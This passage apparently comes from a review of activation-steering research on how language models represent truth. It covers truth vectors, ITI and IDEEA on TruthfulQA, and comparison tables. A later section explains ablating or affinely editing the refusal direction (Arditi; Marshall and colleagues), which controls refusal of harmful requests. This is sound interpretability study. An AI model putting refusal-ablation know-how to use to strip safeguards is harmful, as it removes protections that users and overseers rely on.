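Adding 2t_G changes the t_G component but not the t_P component. For "Paris is not in France", this gives a combination that no ordinary statement produces: the t_G component now indicates a true statement, but the t_P component still indicates that Paris is in France, and the polarity direction still indicates a "not".

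Whether this matters depends on what the model uses. If it uses only the first number, all three vectors work on both kinds of statement. If it computes the answer from the t_P component and polarity, adding 2t_G changes nothing, and adding 2t_A to a false negated statement backfires because the second number rises to 3.6 when it has to fall to −1.2.

Models can use polarity in this way, at least in a related task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* gave two models an assumption and a claim, then replaced a 64-dimensional component of the claim's activation with the one from another prompt. If the replacement changed the claim's polarity, the answer should have switched between true and false. Even in the least successful set of controls, the answers matched the predictions in 88% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Phi-4 Mini. But the models were judging claims against stated assumptions, and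 they may judge facts differently.

### Changing a model's verdict

Before adding any truth vectors, Marks and Tegmark looked for the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true or false. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement about Toronto. The replacements changed the relative probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the last token before the answer. They chose the end of the statement for their interventions.

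The next table gives their results for difference-in-means vectors, tested on affirmative statements about Spanish words. Scores range from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change of verdict).

| Statements used to compute the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
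| "Larger than" only | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The first row corresponds roughly to 2t_A and the second to 2t_G. All the test statements were affirmative, so the first vector should have done better if the models relied on t_P. It did worse in all four comparisons, which suggests that the models' verdicts depend mainly on t_G. The choice of layer may partly explain this, because Marks and Tegmark took their vectors from layer 15, where t_P may already have been weakening. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth axes for affirmative and negated statements about cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

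Marks and Tegmark were surprised to find that including "smaller than" statements alongside "larger than" ones made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but made the vector much less effective in the 13B model. This is probably because the two kinds of comparison have nearly opposite truth directions in that model, so averaging them leaves a short vector. If the two directions were (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average, (1, 0), would be less than a third as long as either. The vector's length doesn't affect how well a probe can classify centred activations, but a shorter vector changes activations less when added to them. In the 70B model, where the directions agree, including "smaller than" statements hardly changed the scores.

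Vector length also complicates the comparison with logistic regression, whose vector for affirmative city statements scored only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would raise the probe's score to that of the average true statement. This makes the logistic regression vector shorter than the difference-in-means vector whenever the two point in different directions, and half as long if they are 60° apart. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the vector's shorter length.

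*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also changed verdicts by adding one vector, a difference-in-means truth vector. This switched almost all True/False labels in the paper's LLaMA, Mistral and SmolLM models, but in its Qwen model it switched all labels on only some of the data. These are best-case results, because the paper reports the layer and strength that switched the most labels for each model.

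### Judging, agreeing and answering truthfully

Steering a model to judge statements as true is different from steering it to say true things, because a vector that makes a model label a false statement "TRUE" makes it less truthful. Both are different from steering it to say yes. The table shows what each kind of vector should do when the model is given the statement "Paris is in Japan" or asked where Paris is.

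| Question | Vector that makes statements seem true | Vector that makes the model agree | Vector that makes answers accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this statement false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where is Paris? | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | France |

The first two vectors have the same effect on the first question, which is the only kind of question *From Directions to Cones* used to train its truth vectors. Neither vector's effect is a reason to expect better answers to open questions. The model might instead become more confident in the answer it was already going to give.

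### Steering models towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to improve the answers themselves. They took questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and trained a separate probe on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting for LLaMA-7B. For every token the model wrote, they added to each selected head's output a multiple of the difference between its mean outputs for true and false answers.

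The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could make every answer true by always saying "I have no comment". The intervention, known as ITI, raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained on the Alpaca collection of requests, and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, another chat model built on LLaMA.

Vicuna improved partly by giving more uninformative answers. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but dividing the main score by this share implies that uninformative answers also rose, from about 7% to 16%. When the models ranked given answers instead of writing their own, their scores rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca and from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna.

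Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of vector in LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, compared with 31.2% with random vectors, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with difference-in-means. Because they tuned the strengths, vector length can't explain why difference-in-means did better here, though it might in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

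Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to the first in their best attention head. It still beat chance, so they concluded that truth lies in a subspace rather than a single direction. This is weak evidence, because repeated probing can count a single difference twice. Their intervention doesn't use the second direction. Even with dozens of heads, it amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, whatever the question.

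### One vector, several, or a different one for each question

Later methods vary the vector or when it is added. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a separate model to generate a correction vector for each question. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier to add its vectors only when needed. When its vectors and classifier were learned from TruthfulQA, it outperformed ITI on two other collections of factual questions, tested with LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

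*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of fixed and varying vectors. For each selected attention head, its method separately sorts the activations for true and false answers into two to six clusters each. It then pairs each false cluster with a true one so that the vectors between paired clusters point in similar directions. While the model answers, the method picks one of these vectors based on the current activation.

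The table compares this method with three that make the same edit for every question. ITI adds fixed difference-in-means vectors at many heads, and CAA (contrastive activation addition) adds one at a single layer. SEA (spectral editing of activations) projects activations onto subspaces associated with true answers and away from those associated with false ones. The scores combine truth and informativeness, as before.

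| Model | Unmodified | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 75.7% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% | 27.1% | 57.2% |

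Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA improved on the unmodified models by an average of 34.2%, compared with 17.4% for SEA, 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. But much of IDEEA's lead comes from the smallest model, whose score doubled from a very low start. Without that model, the averages are about 20% for IDEEA, 21% for SEA, 12% for CAA and 6% for ITI. Using several directions therefore seems to help, but SEA does about as well on average across the five larger models without choosing a direction for each question.

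The reason for IDEEA's gains is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers form several clusters, such as confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a fixed vector pushes the model into whichever it produces most easily. They say that ITI raised refusals in Llama 2 7B, but in their results refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while other kinds of uninformative answers increased. IDEEA cut refusals to 8.1%, but SEA cut them slightly further, to 7.6%.

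The version of IDEEA in the table chooses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, which changes the activation's direction as little as possible. Its advantage might come from disturbing the model less rather than from finding the right kind of truth. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also improved truthfulness without the usual loss of informativeness, raising Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while keeping over 96% of answers informative.

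When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B, their specialised truth directions raised the odds of right answers over wrong ones by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them. The specialised directions helped most when the model already gave the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong one. They helped hardly at all when the wrong answer was more probable, so they rarely corrected the model's mistakes.

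Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with features of sycophantic lies. The direction for sycophantic lies alone did even more harm.

None of these comparisons tests the truth plane's simplest prediction, that an experimenter should add t_A to affirmative statements and t_N to negated ones. The experimenter would have to choose between only two vectors, and could use the polarity direction p to do so.

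### When zero is not neutral

Ablation and addition can both fail to work as intended when ordinary activations lie far from zero along a direction. Ablation sets the component along that direction to zero, but zero may not mean that the concept is absent. Suppose harmless requests have an average component of 5 along the refusal direction, and harmful ones 8. Ablation moves a harmful request from 8 to 0, which is well below the harmless average and may never occur in normal use.

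Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this by measuring refusal from the harmless mean, ν. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant sets the point that counts as no refusal. Their formula is

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀν + αr

The first two terms ablate the direction, the third restores the average harmless component, and the last adds an amount of refusal set by α. Every activation ends up with the average harmless component when α is 0 and the average harmful one when α is 1. The table applies this to two requests whose components start at 4.5 and 8.5.

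| Intervention | Harmless request, from 4.5 | Harmful request, from 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add r | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Ablate r | 0 | 0 |
| Affine formula, α = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Affine formula, α = 1 | 8 | 8 |

Addition preserves the difference of 4 between the requests, so the same strength can have different effects on different prompts. The affine formula removes that difference, then sets both requests to the same level. Marshall and colleagues tested the formula on ten models and found that refusal depended more on α and less on the prompt than it did with addition. The control was still imperfect. Llama 3 8B responded most similarly to harmful and harmless prompts when α was slightly below 0 or slightly above 1, which suggests that the direction doesn't capture everything that affects refusal.

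The correction mattered most in an RWKV model, which processes text with a recurrent network instead of attention. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, while the affine formula with α = 0 produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues concluded from the activations that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure may have avoided this problem. It required that ablating a direction, which sets the activation's component along it to zero, leave behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged. This would have favoured directions along which the component is usually near zero on harmless prompts.

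An affine correction for truth would need more than one constant. Suppose affirmative statements average 3 along t_G when true and 1 when false, while negated statements average 1 when true and −1 when false. The neutral value, halfway between true and false, is then 2 for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones. Ablating t_G sets every statement to 0, which is neutral for negated statements but makes affirmative ones look more false than the average false one. Setting every statement to the overall mean of 1 instead would make all affirmative statements look false and all negated ones look true.

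This could explain why the ablations in *From Directions to Cones* switched nearly every "Yes" to "No" in the larger models. If ablation had only erased the difference between true and false, the models might have guessed instead. Zero may have been on the "false" side, in which case ablation also pushed the models towards "No". But "No" might also be their default answer when that difference is erased. Setting the component to the neutral value for each polarity, instead of to zero, would help separate these explanations.
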